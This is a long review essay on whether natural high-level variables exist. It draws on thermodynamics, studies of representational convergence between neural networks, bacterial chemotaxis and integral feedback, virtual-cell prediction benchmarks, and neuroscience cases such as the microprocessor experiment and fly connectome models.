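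Over shorter times, a being with fine enough control could do better. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined one that watches molecules approach a tiny door between two chambers and lets fast ones through in one direction and slow ones in the other. Two gases with the same volume, temperature and number of molecules can then develop differently, depending on when the door opens. The three numbers no longer predict their own future. Total cholesterol failed in a similar way, because whether it worked as a variable depended on which interventions were possible. (Maxwell's demon doesn't break the second law of thermodynamics, because acquiring and erasing information has a physical cost.)

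Jaynes imagined that argon comes in two kinds that no known experiment can distinguish. A chemist mixes equal amounts of the two and sees no change. Another chemist then discovers a substance that dissolves only one kind. She could have used it to get work out of the mixing, up to about 1,700 joules for a mole of gas at room temperature, so for her the mixed and unmixed gases are in different states. Neither chemist makes false predictions about the experiments available to them. Her description has one more variable than his, and she can recover his by dropping it.

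In both examples, what the observer can do affects how much detail is worth keeping. But most ways of grouping molecular arrangements would be useless to the demon and to both chemists, so neither example shows that observers can divide up a gas however they like.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* offers a position between the two sides. He asks what makes a pattern really present in data, using pictures of black and white bars in which some dots have flipped at random. Sending a 900-dot picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots have flipped, you can instead send a short description of the bars plus about 420 bits of corrections. If a quarter have flipped, the corrections take about 730 bits, and if half have flipped, knowing about the bars saves nothing.

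Dennett holds that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Someone who has noticed it can predict better than chance, with much less computation than working from the full detail would take. In the Game of Life, a five-square shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict, without updating the grid, that the glider will be 100 squares further along after 400 steps, unless it runs into something.

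Several patterns can be real in the same data. One person might use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while another uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both could make money betting against people who guess at random, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which pattern is the true one. On this view, the system determines how well each pattern works, and observers choose among the patterns according to their questions and resources.

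Dennett's definition fits the gas examples well. It is close to the argument that natural abstractions let us reason correctly with little computation, but it makes a weaker claim. It would allow a continuous range of patterns, each slightly more detailed than the last, while the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts a limited set with gaps between them. Researchers could test that prediction by training many learners with different goals and amounts of computing power and seeing whether their concepts fall into separate clusters.

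### What trained networks have in common

Researchers have already compared many networks, though usually with fewer controls. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a few studies of vision models found that the more powerful ones seemed to have more in common. A 2021 paper called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues went further and proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

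Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, which you can treat as a point in space, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each captioned picture, you list the ten nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions, then count how many items appear on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours. Scores rose with the ability of the language model, but even the best pairs of models in 2024 shared only about 16%, or between one and two neighbours out of ten.

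Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can appear more similar than they are. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of points give higher scores to wider networks even when the points are random. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer went with their pictures, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only similarity above the shuffled result.

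Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its score on linear CKA, a measure of the whole arrangement, was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but that there is little evidence they are converging on the overall arrangement.

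In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on them. They therefore added a global test that ignores exact distances. For each of two models, they joined all the points into a tree with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that the two trees shared. Larger models tended to agree more on this test too.

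You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link when the two models disagreed about its length. About 85% of the agreement remained with a lenient penalty, 35–39% with one ten times as strict, and less than 6% with one a hundred times as strict. The last figure doesn't mean the models disagreed almost totally, because at that setting a 1% difference in length already removes nearly two-thirds of the credit. All the figures are roughly what you would expect if the lengths typically differed by 15–20%. More importantly, the advantage of larger models faded as the penalty became stricter.

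Shi, Han and colleagues dispute parts of both studies in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). About 88% of the links that the trees shared joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so the global test mostly repeats the local one. They also argue that the correction can hide a global trend, because it uses the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, correcting the best match turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared the models at fixed layers, the trend stayed positive. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

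Shi and colleagues also re-examined another 2026 study, which found that the share of common neighbours collapsed in larger collections of items and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Part of the collapse occurs because the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items but the closest 0.01% of 100,000. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly constant.

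There is good evidence that capable networks match well above chance in which things they represent as similar, and weaker evidence that they match more exactly. Even the first kind of match doesn't show that they use the same high-level variables. If one person sorted photographs by subject and another sorted them by colour, they would still put some of the same photographs together, because most pictures of forests are green.

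### Similar data and similar learners

Even if networks do share variables, this might reflect what people care about rather than the structure of the world. Vision models mostly learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models from text that people chose to write. Both kinds of data are full of cars and dogs because people care about them. A network that learned only from simulations of quantum systems might have quite different concepts.

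Studies of chemistry models provide some evidence that shared human data doesn't fully explain the similarities between models. Some models represent molecules as strings of symbols and others as graphs or three-dimensional structures, yet they arrange small molecules in similar ways. Models that predict the forces between atoms become more alike as they become more accurate. Chemists still chose the molecules and how to describe them, but the forces don't depend on what chemists find interesting.

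*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) develops the rival explanation by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both needed to swim fast without wasting energy. But this shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks. Similarly, learners may converge on an abstraction because they face similar data and pressures, and may stop converging if their design or training changes.

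The main evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier usually agrees with people about which pictures show apples, but tiny changes chosen to alter its answer can make it label a picture a toaster when a person still sees an apple. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of each picture at different resolutions and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. Turning an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, involved colouring it green and adding spikes.

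The photographs came from the same kind of source, but the more human-like concepts appeared only with a different design, which supports the idea that convergence depends on the learner. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that objects in the world stay the same when seen from nearer or further away. On this view, the new design gave the classifier a fact about the world that it had failed to learn from ordinary training.

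The two hypotheses are also closer than their names suggest. One commenter pointed out that some pressures apply to nearly every learner, such as the need to predict well and to save time and memory. If these pressures are enough to produce an abstraction, there is little left to dispute. The disagreement is about how much else learners must have in common.

### Temperature, trees and humour

For *temperature*, the two hypotheses predict almost the same thing. Any capable being that handles matter in bulk should find it, because it determines which way heat will flow when two things touch. The concept doesn't depend on molecules, since radiation has a temperature too. A being that never dealt with anything larger than a few atoms might not need it.

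They differ more about *tree*. If the world fixes the concept, a capable mind with unfamiliar senses and goals should still form it after enough experience of forests, because examining some trees reveals a great deal about others. If convergence depends on learners being similar, creatures of roughly our size that see and move as we do should commonly form the concept, but other learners should form it less reliably. For example, a network trained on laser scans of hillsides to predict floods might represent the density of the leaf cover and never separate one tree from the next. If such networks consistently began to pick out individual trees when made more capable and given more varied tasks, that would favour Wentworth's view.

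*Humour* is harder, because it depends on people. Neither hypothesis implies that aliens would find anything funny. Humour could still be a natural abstraction for a mind that studies humans, if a single variable accounts for what puns, slapstick and satire have in common and helps predict when people will laugh. There may be no such variable, in which case "humour" would be a human label for several different things.

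On the convergent view, a network could learn a concept of humor from human writing that matches people's judgments of ordinary jokes but differs from them on inputs chosen to fool it, as with the apple and the toaster. Researchers could check by searching for the text that the network rates funniest and testing whether people find it funny.

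## Cells: from molecular networks to functions

Biologists have long lists of the molecules in a cell and often know which ones bind to which. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) asked how much such lists would help them with a system that engineers already understand. He imagined biologists using their usual methods to repair a broken transistor radio, knowing only that it should play music. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway has molecules.

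They would buy many identical working radios, open them and sort the parts by shape, size and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, as geneticists knock out genes. Removing one wire silences the radio. The wire leads to an extendable metal rod, which its discoverers name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds radios that work without the metal rod but need a graphite one, which it names the Really Important Component. The dispute ends when somebody discovers a switch that determines which rod a radio needs.

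An engineer would probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands and a switch for choosing between them. The biologists' results are all correct, but they seem to conflict because the biologists lack the variable "waveband".

Once the biologists had recorded every part, connection and knock-out, they could repair some radios. A burnt component looks and smells different from a good one, so they could replace it. But they couldn't repair a radio if a tunable component had the wrong setting, because neither the component's appearance nor its connections would show this. Lazebnik thought the engineer's advantage was a formal language. A circuit diagram gives a capacitor's capacitance and leaves out its colour, and an engineer can spot an amplifier in the diagram of an unfamiliar device. When colleagues said they knew too little about cells to work this way, he replied that they couldn't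 tell what to measure without a formal description.

The comparison favors engineers, because other engineers designed the radio using the same concepts. Nobody designed the cell, so it might not have a diagram as neat as the radio's. (Neuroscientists later tried their own methods on a real microprocessor.)

### How a bacterium ignores the background

*E. coli*'s search for food, called chemotaxis, is one of the best cases for thinking that parts of a cell have a high-level abstraction. A run between two tumbles usually lasts about a second, and longer if the concentration of food is rising. For this to work, the bacterium has to respond to changes in the concentration and ignore the level itself. Otherwise, in rich surroundings, its sensor would be stuck at one extreme and couldn't detect a further rise. The tumbling rate in steady conditions stays about the same over a 100,000-fold range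 of concentrations. If the concentration goes up and stays up, the cell tumbles less for a while and then returns to its old rate. Biologists call this *exact adaptation*.

The mechanism needs only a few kinds of molecule. Receptors on the cell's surface carry an enzyme, CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then binds to the motors and makes the cell tumble. Food molecules make the receptors less active, so the cell keeps swimming. Two other enzymes adjust the receptors more slowly. CheR attaches methyl groups, which make a receptor more likely to be active, and CheB removes them. (Wentworth told AXRP that phosphate groups do the adapting, but they carry the signal to the motors.)

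This explains why the tumbling rate drifts back towards normal, but not why it returns to the old value. Earlier models achieved that only with precisely matched reaction rates. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a mechanism that doesn't need them. In its simplest form, only methylated receptors can be active, CheR always works at full speed, and CheB acts only on active receptors. If $E_m$ is the number of methylated receptors and $A$ the number of active ones,

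$$\frac{dE_m}{dt} = V_R - V_B\,\frac{A}{K + A}$$

Here $V_R$ is CheR's constant rate, $V_B$ is CheB's maximum rate, and $K$ is the activity at which CheB reaches half that maximum. At rest the two terms balance, which gives

$$A^* = \frac{K\,V_R}{V_B - V_R}$$

This formula doesn't include the concentration of food, the rates at which food molecules bind and unbind, the total number of receptors, or how strongly methylation affects them. Its constants describe CheR and CheB. Changing these constants moves the baseline, but the cell still returns to the new baseline after every disturbance.

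Suppose that CheR adds one methyl group a second, CheB can remove at most three, and $K$ is 10. The baseline is then 5 active receptors. At first, 10 receptors are methylated and each is active half the time. Food arrives and reduces this to a quarter, so the activity drops to 2.5. CheB now removes only 0.6 methyl groups a second while CheR still adds one. Methylated receptors accumulate until there are 20, which brings the activity back to 5. If CheB acted equally on active and inactive receptors, the balance would instead fix the number of methylated receptors, and the activity would stay at half its old value.

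Barkai and Leibler's full model has nine rate constants and three protein concentrations. They randomly changed all of these by a factor of two, and more than 80% of the resulting models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. The time a cell took to adapt was much more sensitive to these changes.

### Methylation as a running total

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that Barkai and Leibler's model contains *integral feedback*, a principle engineers had used for decades. If a heater's output is proportional to how far a room is below its target temperature, the room never quite reaches the target in winter, because the heater gives out heat only while there is a shortfall. An integral controller adds up the shortfall over time and sets the heat according to the running total, so the heat keeps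 increasing until the shortfall is zero and then stays constant. Feedback based on the size of an error or its rate of change can reduce the error but can't remove it completely (Quanta Magazine, 2019).

In the bacterium, the running total is the level of methylation. It rises when activity is below the baseline, falls when activity is above it, and otherwise stays constant. Yi and colleagues argue that any system with perfect and robust adaptation must contain some form of integral control. If so, a biologist who finds such adaptation in an unfamiliar cell knows to look for a variable that accumulates the error, whatever it is made of. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* adds that the cell's ability to measure a rate of change depends mainly on this controller, and hardly at all on the details of the phosphate signal or the motors. Integral control is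 the sort of high-level structure that Wentworth hopes to find.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the explanation by changing the amounts of the pathway's proteins in living cells. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course, reproduces their measurements for CheR. As the amount of CheR increased, the adaptation time fell from about 22 minutes to 1 minute and the resting tumbling rate more than tripled. But the ratio measuring how exactly each strain returned to its baseline stayed between 0.82 and 1.16, where 1 is perfect. The model had predicted that the adaptation time and tumbling rate would change but that cells would still return to their baseline.

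The model also implies that adaptation has a limit. If the cell in the example has only 50 receptors, and a very high concentration of food leaves each methylated one active just 5% of the time, the cell can't restore the baseline, because that would take 100 methylated receptors. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2014) reports that adaptation becomes less exact at high concentrations, probably because the receptors run out of places for methyl groups. The very precise adaptation to aspartate, an amino acid, was an exception among the substances tested. In the paper's simulations, moderate imprecision hardly slowed the cells' movement towards food but left them more scattered around the point where it was most concentrated. For serine and cysteine, two amino acids that slow the bacterium's growth at high concentrations, imprecise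 adaptation may even help by keeping cells away from a harmful dose.

Chemotaxis supports much of Wentworth's argument. Barkai and Leibler already had detailed studies of the proteins and their interactions, and they explained which quantity the network regulates and how. But their explanation depends on a molecular detail, that CheB acts only on active receptors, so biologists needed the data as well. The explanation was also reached without a general theory of abstraction, since control engineers already had the concept.

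### Recurring circuits

The recurring circuits that impressed Wentworth in Uri Alon's textbook are called *network motifs*. One is the *feed-forward loop*, in which one gene regulates a second, and both regulate a third. In 2002, Ron Milo, Alon and colleagues counted 40 of these loops in a map of *E. coli*'s gene regulation with 424 nodes and 519 links. When they shuffled the links but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links the same, they found about 7 on average. *The Plan* points out that mutations can easily connect almost any regulator to any other, so a cell's network could have looked random.

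Alon's group proposed that a motif is common because it does a useful job. The loop, for example, filters out brief signals if the third gene switches on only when both regulators are present. A brief signal ends before enough of the second regulator has built up, so the third gene stays off. A lasting signal switches it on, and when the signal stops, the gene switches off at once.

The same wiring can also serve other functions. If either regulator is enough to switch on the third gene, that gene responds immediately when the signal starts and stays active for a while after the signal stops. If the second gene represses the third, the loop can produce a short burst of activity and, with suitable rates, adapt to a steady signal. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* cites this repressing version as a way for cells to adapt without the feedback found in *E. coli*.

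In 2006, Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark generalized this criticism. They modelled another common motif, in which two regulators both control the same two genes, and found that its behaviour varied widely with the reaction rates. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, attributes the problem to basic network models, which leave out what each node does. The same problem arises in chemotaxis, where an arrow from CheB to the receptors looks the same whether CheB acts on all methylated receptors or only on active ones, even though this difference determines whether adaptation is robust.

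Motif counts show that the network is far from this kind of random graph. The counts alone don't show that natural selection favoured the loops for a particular function, because processes such as gene duplication can also produce repeated patterns.

### Looking for a world model in the equations

Wentworth looked for more than a circuit in the chemotaxis equations. He looked for a naive Bayes model, which has a single hidden cause. A seismologist with many unreliable earthquake sensors might give each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, then add up the scores. Even if she has never studied statistics, her sum works like the evidence in a naive Bayes model.

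A system that turns inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into an output $f(x)$ contains such a model, on Wentworth's definition, if there are functions $G$ and $g_i$ and a constant $c$ for which

$$G\big(f(x)\big) = c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

always holds. Each $g_i$ is the evidence from one input, and $c$ reflects how likely the hidden cause was beforehand. Some systems fail the test. If the output is $x_1 + x_2 x_3$, for example, the only well-behaved solution makes every function constant. Wentworth therefore thinks that whether a system contains a given world model can be an objective matter. He gave this answer to a reader who doubted that *E. coli* has a single set of wants or a single ontology.

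The definition also helps show why Wentworth's test on *E. coli* was underdetermined. Constant functions solve the equation for any system, so he needs a further assumption to exclude them. The equation also still holds if you double $G$, $c$ and every $g_i$, but the same cell then counts as treating each reading as evidence that is twice as strong.

These solutions all describe the same output, so no measurement of the cell's output could decide between them. Barkai and Leibler asked a narrower question, why the activity returns to its baseline, and experiments could test their answer. Considering the link to the outside world, which Wentworth's definition omitted, could narrow the choice. For instance, the methylation level follows the recent concentration of food, which is a reason to call it a record of that concentration.

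Calling the cell an agent can also lead to wrong predictions if it implies that the cell makes the best use of what it senses. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) discusses simulations in which an ideal cell, using all the information from molecules arriving at its surface, climbed a gradient a few times faster than a realistic one. Real cells seem to lose much of that information internally.

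### Predicting without chosen variables

Other researchers hope to predict what cells do without first deciding which variables matter. They train *virtual cells*, models that learn from many measurements how a cell responds to a change such as the loss of a gene. The measurements usually record gene expression, roughly how much each gene is in use. Many of these models are foundation models, large networks that first learn general patterns from millions of cells and then train on a particular task.

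Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. In one test, experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted gene expression for the other 62 pairs. The simple method predicted each pair's effect by adding the logarithmic changes in expression caused by each gene alone. Every deep-learning model had a larger error than this method, which used no data on pairs.

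Addition works well partly because most effects do add up. About 4% of the measurements showed an interaction, meaning that a pair's effect differed clearly from the sum. Addition can't predict any interactions, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues instead compared the models with a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells. None of the models found interactions better than this rule.

The last test was to predict the effect of altering a gene that didn't appear in the training experiments. No deep-learning model consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average of all the training results. The most accurate method was a linear model that described each alteration with ten numbers derived from experiments on another type of cell. Representations that foundation models had learned from atlases of cells helped only slightly. You would expect this if the atlases mostly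 show which genes are active together, since the task is to predict what happens when somebody alters a gene.

The benchmark used only four datasets, all from cell lines grown in laboratories, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Later results are mixed. More than 300 teams made final submissions to the first Virtual Cell Challenge. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports clear progress in distinguishing the effects of different genes, but says the models didn't yet beat naive baselines consistently on every measure. LaPierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* describes competing with a simple method applied to averages over many cells. Several leading teams seem to have used similar methods, while the winners combined features from such averages with a foundation model.

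*A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for a different task, predicting how a known stimulus will affect an unfamiliar group of cells.

### Data, metrics or variables

Some of the disagreement is about how to score models. A common measure, Pearson delta, correlates the predicted and real changes relative to untreated cells. If nearly every alteration stresses the cells in the same way, a model can score well by predicting only that shared response and no effects specific to the altered gene. For example, if the shared response accounts for 90% of the variation in the changes, predicting it alone gives a correlation of about 0.95. *Systema*, a benchmark by Viñas Torné and colleagues, avoids this by measuring how well a model predicts what distinguishes one alteration from the others. On ten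 datasets, simple averages still did about as well as established models.

Miller and colleagues replied to the critics that deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines when the metrics are well calibrated. According to slides from an EMBL workshop (2025), they want metrics that clearly separate a prediction known to be good from one known to be useless. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, considers the question open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. By April 2026, it was clear that different metrics could rank the same models very differently. Under stricter tests, models still captured broad trends in the response to an unfamiliar alteration but missed its specific effects.

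Metrics therefore explain part of the dispute, though probably not all of the shortfall. The success of the ten-number model suggests that more data from interventions should help. But pooling datasets sometimes makes predictions worse, so adding data isn't enough by itself.

Researchers can test whether the variables are at fault by keeping the training data and the metric fixed and changing only how they describe the genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did this with their linear model. With descriptions taken from two foundation models, it predicted better than the average did, but not consistently better than it did with descriptions computed from the training data. Early in 2026, larger datasets with about 2,000 alterations in each of four cell lines showed that some descriptions were much more useful than others. So the choice of variables does seem to matter for prediction, even when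 a computer makes the predictions.

A virtual cell that correctly predicted the effect of every knock-out would spare biologists years of experiments, but it would only give them the kind of table that Lazebnik imagined for the radio. To explain those effects, they would still need to discover variables like the radio's waveband. The ten numbers in the best linear model might point to such variables, but they were chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, and nobody has yet shown that each one corresponds to a process in the cell.

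## Brains: levels of description and what full recordings show

Neuroscientists have long argued about whether to start from an animal's behaviour or from its neurons. They often use terms that David Marr, a vision researcher, set out in 1982. According to *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Marr held that an information-processing system needs an account at three levels. The *computational level* is the problem the system solves, and why. The *algorithmic level* is how the system represents information and what steps it follows. The *implementation level* is the physical parts that hold those representations and carry out those steps.

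A barn owl hunting in the dark has to tell whether a sound comes from the left or the right, which is a problem at the computational level. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a procedure for solving it. Signals from the two ears travel along lines with different delays to a row of detectors, and each detector responds only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, it triggers the detector whose left-hand line is 100 microseconds slower. The detector's place in the row therefore gives the direction. Researchers later found such delay lines and detectors in the owl's brain. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure and different circuits.

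Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, use the owl to argue that the study of behaviour should usually come first. They doubt that any amount of recording and staining would have produced the explanation if nobody had already had Jeffress's idea. Marr made a similar point when he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. (Bats fly without any.)

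Krakauer and colleagues accept that experiments on neurons can establish causes, but they think knowing a cause can leave most of the question unanswered. For example, loss of the chemical messenger dopamine makes people with Parkinson's disease move slowly, and drugs that raise dopamine partly reverse this. Neither fact explains why less dopamine means slower movement. Experiments on how patients move suggested that they had lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast. Other researchers then found cells in mice whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of movement, and suppressing those cells made the mice less vigorous. They knew to look for vigour because of the earlier work on patients.

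Marr's approach requires somebody to know what problem a brain region solves. *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* (2013) points out that the approach has worked well for the senses but less well for regions far from both the senses and the muscles, where often nobody has a plausible account of the problem. Marr himself first tried to use the cerebellum's circuitry to work out how it learns, and later researchers made considerable progress that way. The discovery of the hippocampal cells that signal location began with recordings. So behaviour doesn't always have to come first, but in all these cases the data became useful once somebody had a candidate variable or procedure to compare it with.

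### A microprocessor as a test animal

It is hard to check whether the methods of neuroscience find the right variables in a brain, because nobody knows what those variables are. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors and built a simulation accurate enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

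Students of computing learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and then moves on to the next. One instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard analyses would lead towards this description.

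They began by disabling each transistor in turn, fixing it in the "on" state and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. About 1,565 transistors made no difference, and 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and none is specialised for a game, but a neuroscientist with similar results from an animal might report finding "Donkey Kong cells".

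Other methods misled in different ways:

- *Tuning.* A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. Neuroscientists often treat such a relationship as a clue to what a neuron does. None of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting the brightness.
- *Rhythms.* Average activity over patches of the chip looked much like brain waves, with different rhythms in different places. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.
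- *Forecasting one region from another.* This method, called Granger causality, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- *Wiring.* An algorithm that classifies neurons by their connections sorted one part of the chip into several types of transistor. Some of the groups matched real roles, such as holding a digit between ticks of the clock, but they didn't show how the processor works.

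The most ambitious analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six signals that varied over time. One followed the chip's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These are real high-level variables, but they leave out the instructions and what the chip does with them. Jonas and Kording identified the signals by comparing them with 25 whose purpose they already knew, and someone studying a brain has no such list.

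### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

A brain differs from this processor in almost every physical respect. Neurons are noisy and slow, they work in parallel, and a typical one has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording agree that these differences call for caution, but argue that many of them should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip has one physical type of transistor, far fewer modules and no randomness, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it. They see little reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to work better on a brain.

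This is persuasive for the differences they list, but another is harder to dismiss. The instructions for Donkey Kong come from a cartridge outside the processor, so no part of the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. A brain keeps much of what it has learned in its own connections, and some neurons have specific roles. Removing a single neuron can noticeably change a worm's behavior. The experiment shows that plausible results from these methods can be badly misleading, but it can't show how often this happens in brains.

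Krakauer and colleagues object to how the experiment treated behaviour, since it covered only ten seconds of each game starting up, with nobody playing. An engineer copying the machine would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip meets those requirements. They think that even a full recording of a whole game would explain little without a hypothesis of this kind.

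Jonas and Kording had complete data and a perfect simulation, so their result strongly supports Wentworth's claim that these are not enough for understanding. It gives less support to his claim that missing variables are the main obstacle, because only one of the three things they say would have helped is clearly a missing abstraction. That one is a theory, since knowing that processors contain adders would have let them look for one. The other two are better methods of analysis and experiments that controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running.

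### Low-dimensional activity

Many neuroscientists think that the best high-level variables describe populations of neurons. Write $x(t)$ for the activity of $N$ recorded neurons at time $t$. The hope is that a much shorter list $z(t)$ nearly determines it:

$$x(t) \approx W z(t), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} \approx f(z)$$

Each entry of the matrix $W$ measures how strongly one neuron follows one of the new variables. If 100 neurons all follow mixtures of three signals, three numbers are enough to reconstruct the activity of all 100. Newer methods replace $W$ with a curved mapping. In the second equation, the new variables also follow a law of their own. Testing whether they do is close to the closure test, with the activity of individual neurons as the detail. *From reductionism to realism* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely, 2025) cites work on movement in which researchers think such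 variables represent physical space.

A short list of activity patterns may reflect the simplicity of the experiment more than the limits of the brain. If a monkey only reaches for eight targets, its brain may produce few distinct patterns, even if it could produce many more. Jonas and Kording gave a similar warning about their six signals, because the chip had done nothing except start three games.

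The fly's internal compass is a more convincing case. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a physical ring of neurons in the fly's brain that tracks which way the fly is facing. When the fly turns, the connections between the neurons move the patch of active neurons around the ring. One number, the angle of the patch, summarises the whole ring's activity. Anatomy, wiring and activity all point to this same variable, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one method.

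### Three features of a cortical neuron

A single neuron is also complicated enough to need an abstraction. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receives thousands of signals a second through synapses, the connections spread over its branches. Detailed models of such a neuron have thousands of parameters for the shape of the branches and the electrical properties of their parts. Neuroscientists placed models like these in a simulated piece of rat cortex and looked for the fewest features of the input that would predict when the neuron fired.

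They grouped the synapses by distance from the cell body, by how recently each had been active, and by whether it excited or inhibited the cell. They then searched for the weights that gave the best predictions. Three features were enough: where the active synapses were, when they had been active, and whether the neuron itself had just fired. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{spike at } t) = g\Big(\sum_i a(d_i)\, b(t - t_i) \;-\; h(t)\Big)$$

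Here $d_i$ is the distance of synapse $i$ from the cell body, and $t_i$ is when it was active. The functions $a$ and $b$ weight the synapse's input by distance and time, with separate versions for excitation and inhibition. The penalty $h$ is large just after a spike, and $g$ turns the total into the probability of a spike. This formula predicted the neuron's spikes with 97% accuracy. Seven model neurons with very different shapes and electrical properties carried out essentially the same computation.

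The result holds for one condition, in which something touches a whisker of an anaesthetised rat. When a rat moves its whiskers to explore, the formula needs additional features. The 97% measures agreement with the detailed simulation, because experimenters can't yet record every input to a living neuron. The researchers had tested the simulation against real recordings, but any mistakes in the simulation carry over to the short formula.

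Within those limits, this is a good abstraction by the standards used so far. The researchers fixed the query in advance and found that most of the detail didn't affect the answer. They also began without a hypothesis about the neuron's computation, which counts against the strongest version of the behaviour-first view. But they chose which groupings to try, and the formula describes when the neuron fires but doesn't explain what the rat's brain uses the spikes for.

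### What complete wiring diagrams have added

A *connectome* is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2017 Krakauer and colleagues still called the understanding of its behaviour frustratingly incomplete. In 2024 a large consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. A complete map of a male fly's central nervous system followed in September 2026. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, so researchers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

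The map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and, with some prediction, whether they excite or inhibit. As Mineault explains, it doesn't give the strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of the neurons. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, found that a model can do surprisingly well without them. They gave more than 125,000 neurons identical properties. When neuron $j$ fires, the voltage of neuron $i$ changes by

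$$\Delta v_i = c\,A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, with a minus sign if they inhibit, and $c$ is one constant for the whole brain. A neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires in turn. With only $c$ adjusted, by trial and error, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond when the fly tastes sugar and which ones it needs in order to extend its mouthparts and feed.

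The second prediction is about an intervention, so the model does more than forecast. The model also shows that, for this behaviour, the pattern of connections matters much more than the differences between individual neurons. But it doesn't identify a procedure in Marr's sense, because anyone who wants to know what the intermediate neurons compute still has to interpret 125,000 voltages.

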